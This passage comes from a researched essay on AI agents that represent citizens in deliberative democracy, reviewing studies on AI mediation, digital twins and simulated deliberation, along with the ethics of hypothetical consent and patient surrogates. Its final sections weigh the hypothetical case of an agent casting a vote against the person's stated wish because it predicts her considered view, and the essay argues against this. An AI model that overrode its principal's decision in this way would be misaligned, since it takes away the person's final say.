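5. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the members rank those.
6. The members choose between the winning first draft and the winning revision.

The system therefore predicts people's preferences too, but only for a few minutes, until they rank the statements themselves.

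The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and used Chinchilla, a now very old model. In one experiment, a member of each group served as mediator. Mediators received some training and were promised a bonus for writing statements their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine would beat a good one. People preferred the revised statement to the first draft in about two-thirds of cases. Groups also ranked revisions that used their critiques above revisions that ignored them, which suggests the critiques helped.

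Tessler and colleagues also measured whether groups came closer together. Their index of agreement is

agreement = | % who agree − % who disagree |.

On the agreement index, a group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The index rose by about 8 points on average, which is equivalent to one person moving from the minority to the majority in every five discussions. In separate groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement didn't change. But when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, groups converged by a similar amount, so the format may matter more than the AI.

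The system also ran a virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people, chosen to reflect the UK population, discussed nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. Opinion did not change on Brexit, but it moved in a consistent direction on five of the other questions. For instance, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%.

It is doubtful how much deliberation this involved. The assembly heard no experts and the machine doesn't check facts, so five misinformed people could get a well-written statement of their shared mistake. Participants never spoke to one another, and Chwalisz and colleagues say it would be hard to call the process deliberation at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a different criticism from a scholar named Volpe, who argues that the machine is based on a misreading of its namesake, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas,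 because he didn't hold that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it because the process was fair.

The critique is probably the most valuable step for Maria, because she has to read a statement that includes other people's reasons and say what is wrong with it. In doing so she deliberates, though only for a few minutes.

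In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and colleagues return to the system to examine what Fishkin calls a trilemma. Democratic reformers want political equality, mass participation and thoughtful deliberation, but existing methods tend to deliver only two. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't require them to deliberate. Online forums can be open to all and allow discussion, but organised groups may dominate them. A deliberative poll treats its participants equally and gets them to deliberate, but it involves only a few hundred people.

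AI mediation might ease the trilemma because a machine can read far more opinions than a person can. The assessment imagines 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground within each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally across the clusters, so that residents could inspect the statement at each level. This process might also produce a bland statement that nobody objects to. Tessler and colleagues add that an AI could help each person learn about the subject and put their view into words before the group meets, which is close to what Maria's agent would do. They acknowledge that the format loses much of the trust and empathy people build face to face, and that nobody knows whether participants would act in good faith if the outcome mattered. Lazar and Manuali similarly argue that participants in this whole line of research are like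 jurors, with little at stake, and that almost any method would look good under those conditions.

### Speaking for yourself or sending an agent

Do people who have tried both prefer to speak for themselves? Anthis, Burke and colleagues put the question to 746 Americans in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. "Pluralistic agents" is their term for AI representatives. Each participant divided a budget among four priorities on some topic in AI policy. For deepfakes, the priorities were better detection tools, teaching people to spot fakes, punishing those who post them, and letting people have fakes of themselves removed. Everyone went through three processes in random order, each on a different randomly chosen topic:

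- In **direct discussion**, the participant joined a text discussion with four AI agents, each playing an invented person. Another AI wrote and revised the group's budget.
- With **pluralistic agents**, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion.
- With a **single AI**, one model interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews with invented people, and wrote the budget alone.

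| | Direct discussion | Pluralistic agents | Single AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks for the participant | The participant | An agent that interviewed them | Nobody, as there is no discussion |
| Average satisfaction, from 1 to 10 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.1 |

Participants were most satisfied when they spoke for themselves, less satisfied when an agent spoke for them, and least satisfied with the single AI. On a questionnaire, they also rated the procedure in both discussions as fairer than the single AI, but the difference in fairness between speaking and being represented was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that people would find direct discussion fairer.

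Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% is consistent with the results of a satisfaction questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, but on the ten-point scale in the table, agents recovered 0.8 of 1.5 points, or just over half.

Participants also divided the budget themselves before and after each process. Their own allocations changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after an agent represented them. The difference is statistically significant but small, which casts some doubt on the idea that people must speak for themselves to reconsider. Being interviewed and seeing what the agents produced may both have made them think. The study had no group that divided the budget twice without either process,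 so some of the change in both conditions could be the ordinary variation that appeared among the controls in the Meta forums. Participants may also have changed their budgets without considering them more carefully.

The comparison also leaves out what Lazar and Manuali care about most, discussion with other people who disagree. In the "direct" discussion, participants spoke only with AI agents, and some found it hard to keep up with them. When the researchers asked people to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans, they split evenly, but they were imagining the human discussion. A real discussion with nine other parents might have pleased them more than either AI process, or much less.

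One result does support the case for taking part. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and hadn't said things they wouldn't say. When Anthis and colleagues adjusted for those judgements, the preference for direct discussion barely shrank, so people seem to have wanted to speak for some reason other than distrust of the agent's accuracy. One complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another felt their agent had been steamrolled. Participants whose agents were told to be less cooperative, and so pushed harder for them, viewed being represented more favourably.

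In a separate experiment with 5,947 discussions among agents representing invented people, an agent brought the final budget closer to its person's wishes if it was instructed to write more, cooperate less or state preferences in figures. Speaking later also helped. Of the five models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

### The limits of attention

Helping people deliberate takes up their time, and they have little to spare. Low and colleagues point out that AI mediation speeds up the mediator without reducing the time participants must spend. Hidalgo counted 6,000 bills in one term of the US House of Representatives. If Maria gave each bill the 15 minutes that the Habermas Machine needs for a question, she would spend about 14 hours a week on them for two years. If she gave each a weekend, she would need 115 years.

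Lazar and Manuali think that deliberation is limited more by people's unwillingness to spend time on it than by a shortage of facilitators. But Anthis and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Neblo and colleagues, which found that more people are willing to deliberate than researchers had assumed, partly because they are unhappy with ordinary politics. Still, people who are willing to attend a discussion may not have time when one is held.

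Scarce attention also makes the help unequal. The professor of child psychology can take up her agent's offer of a briefing and a discussion group, but the night-shift worker often can't. If agents helped whoever accepted and followed everyone else's current views, the people with the most free time would gain the most. Predicting what the worker would think after deliberation has its faults, but it would take none of the worker's time. Organisers can pay people to attend, as Fishkin proposed for Deliberation Day, and an agent can offer twenty minutes on the bus when a weekend is impossible, but neither makes up for having so little free time.

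The best reply is that nobody has to deliberate about everything. Maria could study two or three questions a year and let her agent represent her on the others. If a million people each studied two of 200 issues, an average of 10,000 people would study each one, far more than take part in any deliberative poll. They wouldn't be a cross-section of the population, since parents would choose the social media ban and landlords would choose rent control. Each person could instead pick one issue and be assigned the other at random, so that some people with no stake in an issue would also study it.

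The agent could also help Maria choose which questions to spend her time on. It could suggest those where her stated reasons conflict, or where it is least sure what she would say. This would be a better use of a weekend than confirming a view she has held for twenty years. Suggesting questions would also give the agent some power over what she thinks about, so she ought to be able to see the whole list and ignore the suggestions.

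This division of labour makes the third option practical, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do about issues Maria never studies. On those, it must still act on her current views or predict her considered ones, though it would have more evidence to work from. Suppose a bill on age checks for online gambling comes up a year later, in a month when Maria is busy. From her weekend on the social media ban, the agent has a record, in her own words, of why she gave up a measure she wanted: adults would have had to hand over identity documents. The agent would still have to guess her considered view of the gambling bill, but it could base that guess on a judgement she had actually made.

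## Can AI predict what a person would think after deliberating?

To predict what Maria would conclude about the gambling bill, her agent has to guess where she stands now, unless it has already asked her, and how a weekend of briefings and discussion would change her mind. Researchers have tested the first kind of guess much more than the second.

### Predicting views people already hold

The 2024 Brazilian experiment by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo was an encouraging start, but its models were trained and tested on choices from the same list of policies. An agent faced with a new bill has to extrapolate further from the choices it was trained on.

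Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, set this harder task. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, cognitive ability, economic choices and demographics. Then they ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and compared people's answers with those of their twins. They scored each answer as

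accuracy = 1 − | person's answer − twin's answer | / range of the scale.

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The researchers also calculated a correlation, which shows whether the twins of people who gave higher answers than others also gave higher answers. It is 1 if the two sets of answers line up perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

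| What the predictions were based on | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The same model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The same model with over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629, so 0.748 is less impressive than it looks. The 500 answers helped somewhat to tell people apart, but they did not clearly improve accuracy over the 14 demographic facts.

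Earlier results looked better. Peng and colleagues cite a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on a well-known American survey. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that this kind of figure is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency when they answer the same questions two weeks later. The adjustment is reasonable because a twin shouldn't be expected to match people better than they match themselves. In an earlier test of the 500-question twins, accuracy was 72% and relative accuracy 88%, which implies that people reproduced their own answers with only about 82% accuracy. But that test didn't check how accurately 14 demographic facts would have predicted the answers.

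Interviews may still give a model more information than questionnaires do. Peng and colleagues couldn't test this because Park's data aren't public. Maria's agent has a record of her views in her own words, which the twins in the table lacked. Writing of that kind helped the agents that Jarrett and colleagues trained.

### Being right about a group and wrong about its members

Suppose 60 of 100 parents support the social media ban. A model could predict exactly 60 supporters and still be wrong about 80 of the parents, if it mistook 40 supporters for opponents and all 40 opponents for supporters. The total would be accurate enough for a poll, but an agent casting one parent's vote would do better to guess at random than to use the model.

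Models can be quite good at predicting overall poll results when a question is familiar. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested a system that came within about two points of real polls on Donald Trump's approval rating and on voting for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. They published the test with Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, so they have an interest in the result. The pattern is still plausible, because a model's training data contain many polls about Trump.

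The twins that Peng and colleagues tested also predicted group averages poorly. Their predictions differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which makes them about as informative as a poll of ten people.

Deliberation widens the gap between predicting a group's average view and predicting each person's view. Goyal and colleagues found that participants' positions relative to one another change, so even a perfect forecast of the new average wouldn't identify who had moved.

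### Simulated citizens in South Korea

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, asked whether AI agents could stand in for a whole deliberating public. They started with current opinions, having GPT-6-sol answer eight policy questions as each of 640 invented Korean citizens with short biographies. The questions came from two national surveys, so the researchers could compare the answers with those of real Koreans.

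The simulated citizens' answers differed from those of real respondents by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. For example, all the simulated citizens preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave benefits, while 61% of real respondents did. In 110 comparisons where one group in the survey favoured a position more than another, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49 and in the opposite direction in 51. Five other models were 23 to 31 points off in a question-by-question comparison.

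The simulated citizens were also too much alike. On environmental questions that asked for a first and second choice from a list, two simulated citizens with the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair about 46% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people with the same characteristics.

Jang and colleagues then put the agents in groups of six, with three on each side of a question, and had them debate for three rounds. The debates seemed to go well, in that the agents answered one another's points, most gave reasons for both sides, and between 35% and 50% changed sides.

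To find out whether the debate had caused these changes, the researchers ran a "sealed monologue", in which each agent again spoke three times but saw only its own earlier statements. The groups ended with nearly the same views as they had after the debate. On support for families, three of the six agents at first preferred tax breaks to cash payments. By the end almost none did, whether or not they had seen the others' arguments. In five of the six models, the average difference between debate and monologue was less than half an agent per group.

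The other agents had some effect. A group's results differed more between a debate and a monologue than between two runs of the same monologue, by about a third of an agent for GPT-6-sol. Most of this extra difference came from the one question that initially divided the simulated citizens.

People can also change their minds by thinking alone, as the Australian citizens' jury suggested, so a change without discussion is not necessarily unrealistic. But the jurors had heard witnesses, while these agents had received no new information. GPT-6-sol's agents changed 16% of their answers when they were asked again without being allowed to speak. One line reminding them of their starting position cut the share who changed sides from about half to almost none. If Maria's agent simulated her weekend in this way, the simulated Maria might turn against the ban because of the prompt's wording.

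### The Shin-Kori poll

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. Among members who had taken a side, 57.0% favoured resuming construction in the first survey, 59.3% in the second and 59.2% in the third.

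Jang and colleagues built 498 agents for each model from the records of people who had answered the first survey. They chose these people to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. The agents gave their opinion, read a short summary of each side's arguments, gave their opinion again, and then debated in groups of six. In a separate run, the researchers told each agent which side, if any, its real counterpart had taken in the first survey.

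| Share for resuming, among those who took a side | Before information | After information | After discussion | After discussion, if told the person's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real panel** | **57.0%** | **59.3%** | **59.2%** | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 51.4% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
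| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 51.8% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 52.8% |

After the ordinary debate, all six models had a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel had recommended resuming it. Reading the summaries moved five of the six models towards halting, while information had moved the panel slightly towards resuming. For every model, the sealed monologues again ended within 9 points of the debates.

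The forecasts in the last column are better, with majorities for resuming in five of the six models, but they improved because the agents mostly took the side the researchers had given them. Among agents whose own answer after reading the summaries differed from that side, between 88% and 100% ended on it. The agents were copying people's current views, as an agent with no ability to predict deliberation would.

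All six models correctly stated what the real panel had recommended when the researchers asked them directly, so ignorance of the outcome doesn't explain the failure. Disguising the case with a fictional plant name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues gave agents an argument against their position and varied only the source it was attributed to. With GPT-6-sol, 18% of agents switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 93% when it was labeled as the agent's own previous statement.

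Although the panel's percentages were steady, the share of members who were undecided fell from 35.8% at the first survey to 3.3% by the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming therefore rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. A crude forecast that nobody would switch sides, and that the undecided would split like everyone else, would have put the final share for resuming at 57.0%, which is closer to the actual result than any of the six debates came. The forecast worked because the balance between the two sides barely shifted on this panel, and it would have failed badly on several of the proposals in Dallas.

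The test has important limits. Each agent was given only five facts about the person it simulated (age, sex, province, occupation and party) and nothing about that person's reasons. The agents' discussion was also much thinner than the real one, which had expert presentations, questions and moderators. The researchers ran all six models with reasoning switched off. The organisers released individual records only for the first survey, so nobody can check whether a particular agent's answers changed when the real person's did. Jang and colleagues give strong evidence against using such simulations to forecast what a public would think after deliberating, but they leave open how well an agent could forecast Maria's views after interviewing her at length.

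### Predicting who changes their mind

Studies of how individuals change their views come closer to Maria's case, though they usually involve little deliberation. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recruited 391 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments about it, and rated it again. The topics were universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Six models predicted each person's second rating from their first rating, the comments, and their demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic.

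Five of the six models showed no clear bias on average, but they were much less reliable about individuals. GPT-5-Mini's average prediction was off by only 0.01 points, but its typical error for one person was 0.82 points, because its predictions were too high for some people and too low for others. Even the best model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, had a typical error of 0.64 points.

The models predicted small changes too often. Participants kept their first rating more often than the models predicted, and those who changed it tended to move further. The models also couldn't predict which of the three comments a person would find most convincing. Their rankings were almost unrelated to the person's own. This is a problem for an agent that is supposed to work out which arguments would change Maria's mind.

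The person's first answer was the most useful input. When the models had to predict that as well, all six failed, and removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. The main comparison doesn't include the simplest forecast, that each person's second rating will equal the first. Pohl and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could add that forecast.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, compared AI personas with the participants in a real deliberation, the America in One Room weekend in Dallas. They gave models 13 demographic facts about each participant and had the resulting personas answer questions before and after reading balanced briefing materials. On five questions about the opposing party, such as whether its supporters were thinking clearly, the real participants became 0.21 points less hostile on an eleven-point scale.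 GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile. Hostility fell five to seven times as much among the personas of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B as it had among the real participants, and it hardly changed among DeepSeek V3's.

Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing in their study with articles on the history of pasta, gardening and chess. The personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini then became 0.75 points less hostile to the other party, more than three times the change a weekend of deliberation had produced in people.

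GPT-5.1 did better on policy, where it moved in the wrong direction on 12 of 47 questions. This result matters more for Maria than the one about hostility, because an agent voting on the ban needs to predict opinions about policy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the participants had discussions and expert panels while the personas mostly had only the briefing. Adding a simulated discussion brought GPT-5.1 closer to the human result but raised Gemini's exaggeration from 6.5 to 18 times.

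Simulated discussions also seem to produce too much agreement. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed 100 human groups' discussions of a logic puzzle, with each participant replaced by an agent that started from that person's answer. Of the 45 groups in which everyone had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. The agents replaying those discussions did so 85% of the time in an ordinary chat mode and 96% in a reasoning mode. These figures may not apply to the ban, because a logic puzzle has a correct answer and the ban doesn't. But *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) also reports that models shown other people's opinions change their answers more readily than people do. An agent with this tendency would predict too often that Maria would change her mind.

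### When a prediction beats the current view

How accurate does a prediction have to be before it is a better guide to Maria's considered view than what she says now? For a yes-or-no question, three quantities settle this:

- *c* is the share of people who would change sides after deliberating.
- *s* is the share of those changers whom the agent correctly flags.
- *f* is the share of non-changers whom the agent wrongly flags.

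The simplest forecast is that nobody changes, and it is right about everyone who doesn't, a share of 1 − *c*. An agent that switches the vote of everyone it flags is right about the changers it catches and the non-changers it leaves alone, so its accuracy is

*cs* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*).

Subtracting 1 − *c* leaves *cs* − (1 − *c*)*f*. Prediction therefore wins only if

*cs* > (1 − *c*)*f*.

The agent must switch more votes correctly than incorrectly. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 people would change sides and the agent identifies half of them.

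| Out of 100 people | If *f* = 0.10 | If *f* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Changers correctly flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Non-changers wrongly flagged | 8 | 12 |
| Right if the agent follows its predictions | 82 | 78 |
| Right if the agent assumes no change | 80 | 80 |

Most people keep their original view after deliberating, so a small rise in wrongly predicted changes is enough to make the agent worse than one that makes no predictions. Even in the successful case, 8 of the 18 people whose votes the agent switched would have kept their original view. If wrongly switching a vote is worse than leaving one out of date, the agent has to be even more accurate. In this example, it loses its advantage once a wrong switch counts as more than 1.25 times as bad as an outdated vote.

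In tests, some models have fallen far short of this standard. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark the replies that change their view. The models judged 3,016 successful replies and as many unsuccessful ones. They were right between 54% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

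Half of the replies had changed the poster's mind, so *s* and *f* can be calculated from the published error rates. Rearranging the inequality shows that prediction would be worthwhile only if at least *f* / (*s* + *f*) of people would change their minds.

| Model and instruction | Changers flagged (*s*) | Non-changers flagged (*f*) | Share of changers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, answering as the poster | 38% | 27% | 41% |
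| MiniMax-M2.5, answering as the poster | 57% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, answering as the poster | 84% | 75% | 47% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, answering as an observer | 24% | 17% | 42% |

An agent with these error rates should act on its predictions only if more than four in ten people would change sides. Changes of about that size do happen. In Dallas, at least 39% of the Republicans dropped their support for making undocumented immigrants go home first. Such large changes are less likely on a familiar issue such as the ban. The models in this study had no information about the posters beyond their posts, and an agent with more information about Maria might do considerably better.

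In the two Gemini rows, the model flagged 84% of the posters who changed their minds when told to play the poster, but only 24% when told to predict as an outside observer. All eight models predicted a change less often as observers.

An agent could also act only on its most confident predictions. Suppose it correctly flagged 20% of the people who would change their minds and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. If 20 in every 100 people would change their minds, it would switch about six votes, four of them correctly, and be right about 82 people overall. It would do as well as the first agent in the illustration while overriding far fewer people. This depends on the agent's confidence being well founded, which somebody would have to test.

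The calculation leaves out people who start without a view. More than a third of the Shin-Kori panel was undecided at first, so an agent acting for one of them would have to predict, ask or abstain. A prediction would only have to be right more than half the time to be informative.

### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would be to register forecasts of what named individuals will think after a real deliberation, then compare them with what those people concluded. No study seems to have done this by early December 2026. Pohl and colleagues matched predictions to individuals, but their participants only read three comments, and the models made their predictions afterwards. Wali and Tayyab had individual records from a 2019 deliberative poll, but its results have long been public.

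The test could be part of the next large deliberative poll:

1. Before the briefing materials go out, an agent interviews every participant and member of the control group, and each person answers the questionnaire.
2. For each person and question, the agent records the probability of each possible answer after the weekend. The researchers lodge these forecasts with an outside registry and keep them from participants and moderators, so that nobody can try to fulfil them.
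3. The participants deliberate, and then everyone answers the questionnaire again.
4. The researchers score the forecasts against the assumption that nobody changes.

The researchers should also use other baselines. One would add the average change among people of Maria's party and background to her initial view, and another would use an enlightened-preference model. If the agent predicted no better than these, its long interview with Maria would have added nothing. The researchers could also run the same model with and without the interview.

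The control group matters because an agent that knows Maria has no firm opinion might predict from that alone that she will waver. That would be useful to know, but it isn't a prediction of what deliberation would do. The agent should make a separate forecast for each member of the control group and predict how the two groups will differ.

Probabilities allow a finer score than counting right and wrong votes. *Change My View?* (2026), which forecasts whether people on the same Reddit forum will change their opinions, uses the Brier score. For one forecast, this is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent gives a 70% chance that Maria will end up opposed to the ban and she does, the score is 0.09. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that gave her a 0% chance of opposing it would score 1. The study measures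 how much a model improves on a baseline that gives everyone the same probability, based on how often people change their minds in general.

The test would need many participants. In the illustration above, prediction beat the assumption of no change by 82% to 80%. With the 523 participants of the Dallas weekend and a single question, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.9 points, so a 2-point advantage could easily be luck. The advantage would be twice its standard error with about 1,800 people. Asking each person many questions would help, but less than getting the same number of answers from new people, because one person's answers tend to be related.

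## Who decides which of a person's views counts

Suppose an agent passed such a test and almost always correctly predicted what people conclude after a weekend of deliberation. It predicts that Maria would end up opposing the social media ban, but she still says she supports it. The agent would know something important about her, but that knowledge alone would not entitle it to vote against the ban in her name.

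### Hypothetical consent

The usual argument for having the agent vote no is that Maria would agree to it. Doctors give blood to an unconscious patient because she would say yes if she were awake. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) describes a harder case, in which the person objects. A man is about to step onto an unstable bridge, and you can't warn him in time because you share no language. You hold him back against his will, and it seems to matter that he would consent if he knew the bridge was unstable. On this view, Maria is like the man because she doesn't know that the ban would make every adult upload identity documents, and if she knew, she would want the agent to vote no.

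The political philosopher John Rawls used hypothetical agreement on a larger scale. He argued for principles of justice on the grounds that people would choose them if they didn't know their own talents, tastes or convictions. Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". People who actually agree to a bad bargain have a reason to keep to it, but a hypothetical agreement gives them no such reason.

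Dworkin's example is a poker game. Halfway through a hand, the players find that the pack is a card short. One suggests throwing in the hand, and another refuses because he is about to win. He would certainly have accepted a rule that such hands be thrown in if somebody had raised it before the game. But Dworkin thinks that saying so only points out that the rule is fair, and that the player's imaginary agreement adds nothing.

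In a second example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable, and no court could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. This example weakens the agent's case less, because the owner's hypothetical consent comes from before he knew the painting's value, whereas Maria's would come from knowing more. Someone who favours considered views could say that the better-informed choice should prevail in both cases. But the owner's informed choice is also his actual choice, so the example can't show whether it has authority because it is informed or because he actually makes it.

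The poker example is harder to answer. Suppose Maria would oppose the ban because of the identity documents. If that is a good reason to vote no, the agent could rely on it directly, without mentioning what she would agree to. It would then be voting on its own judgement of the reasons, as a trustee does. Enoch argues more generally that if hypothetical consent is supposed to justify an act, and certain reasons explain why the person would consent, then those reasons justify the act by themselves.

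Enoch thinks this argument fails in some cases, because a person's deepest commitments can matter whether or not they are sound. Suppose two unconscious patients need blood. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids it. The other would refuse only because of a fear of needles that he wishes he didn't have. Giving blood seems much worse in the first case, even to a doctor who thinks Christian Science is false. The doctor has a reason to respect the patient's deep commitments, and would have the same reason if the patient held a different faith. An agent could likewise vote no out of respect for Maria's commitment to keeping the state out of family life, without sharing that commitment.

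### Having the last say

Autonomy also includes having the last say over some decisions, which hypothetical consent can't provide. In Enoch's example, his daughter is worried about his health and won't pass him the salt at dinner. He tells her that he understands the risk and wants it anyway. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but the decision is his, and it doesn't matter that he would have decided differently under other conditions. Enoch calls this kind of autonomy sovereignty and distinguishes it from non-alienation, which protects people's deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy non-alienation, but sovereignty depends on what the person actually decides.

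Enoch believes politics is largely about sovereignty. He calls it "entirely ludicrous" to force a policy on someone and claim that her deeper commitments approve of it. An agent that votes against Maria's wishes does something milder, since it isn't forcing a policy on her. But a ballot gives her only a say in the decision, and the agent would be using it to oppose what she wants.

An agent can respect a person's sovereignty and still make small corrections. If a composer's score contains what looks like a wrong note, an editor who changes it may be carrying out her decision. If she insists that the note is right, the editor can argue with her, but can't change it and claim to be respecting her authority. If Maria's agent notices that the ballot asks whether to *reject* the ban and that she has answered yes, it should suspect a slip and check with her.

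The man at the bridge is a special case because nobody can explain the danger in time. If an interpreter arrived and he still wanted to cross, holding him back would be harder to justify. Maria's agent speaks her language and can tell her about the identity documents in one sentence.

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for her own good, as Enoch's daughter does. A trustee that votes against Maria's wishes because the ban would harm her is paternalistic. An agent that follows her predicted considered view appeals to her judgement instead of her good, but it also sets aside what she says, and it can sound more respectful while doing so. Maria may owe other people a considered vote because it affects their children, but the same would be true of voters who have no agent, and nobody corrects their ballots.

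### Surrogates for patients

When an adult loses the capacity to make decisions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative. In many countries the surrogate must follow the standard of substituted judgement and choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. Better prediction helps only with the first. The main alternative, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, is the best-interests standard. Under this standard, the surrogate acts as a trustee and chooses whatever most promotes the patient's well-being.

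Surrogates are not very good at substituted judgement. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes 16 studies that gave patients hypothetical scenarios, such as whether they would want resuscitation while in a coma, and had surrogates guess their answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't help. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, gives a median agreement of 71% and a range from 33% to 100%. However, it includes a 1994 study in which surrogates were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences.

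High agreement can also be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates guessed whether patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 192 of 200 guesses were right. But nearly everyone wanted the drug. Of the five patients who would have refused it, surrogates identified one. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

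Patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5% of the time. If the surrogates had guessed at random in those proportions, they would have agreed with the patients in 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95.1%, of cases. The observed agreement was 96%, so κ is only 0.18. A κ of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. κ was even lower in the study's other three scenarios.

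Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse. On a set of fairly easy scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

Part of the problem may be that surrogates cannot entirely put their own wishes aside, as *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes. Language models have a similar weakness when they vote as trustees. Yet *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites several studies in which most patients wanted their loved ones to decide for them. Patients may not know how often relatives guess wrong. But they may also care who decides, in which case a more accurate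 predictor wouldn't necessarily be a better representative.

### Predictors trained on one person

Some ethicists objected to statistical rules like this one because the rules base predictions of a patient's wishes on what other people want. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a predictor based on the individual, known as the P4. It would be a language model further trained on material such as the patient's emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. In a reply to their critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say that they haven't yet finished a prototype. They point to a related system, built with other machine-learning methods, that was right up to 70.6% of the time, which is about as good as a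 typical surrogate.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a model trained on a patient's writings to predict her treatment preferences fails whether or not those writings show what she would want. If they do, doctors and relatives should read them, taking into account the date, the audience and any sign that she was joking, which the model loses in training. If they don't, the model will still produce a confident answer in her style, based on patterns in other people's text. Marchegiani would instead have an AI search the writings and quote relevant passages, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

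This is a good criticism, but it leaves too little room for inference. In the gambling bill example, the record of why Maria gave up the social media ban doesn't mention gambling, but it is evidence about her own reasons. An agent could infer her view of the bill from that record and show her the passage it relied on, so that she could say whether gambling is different.

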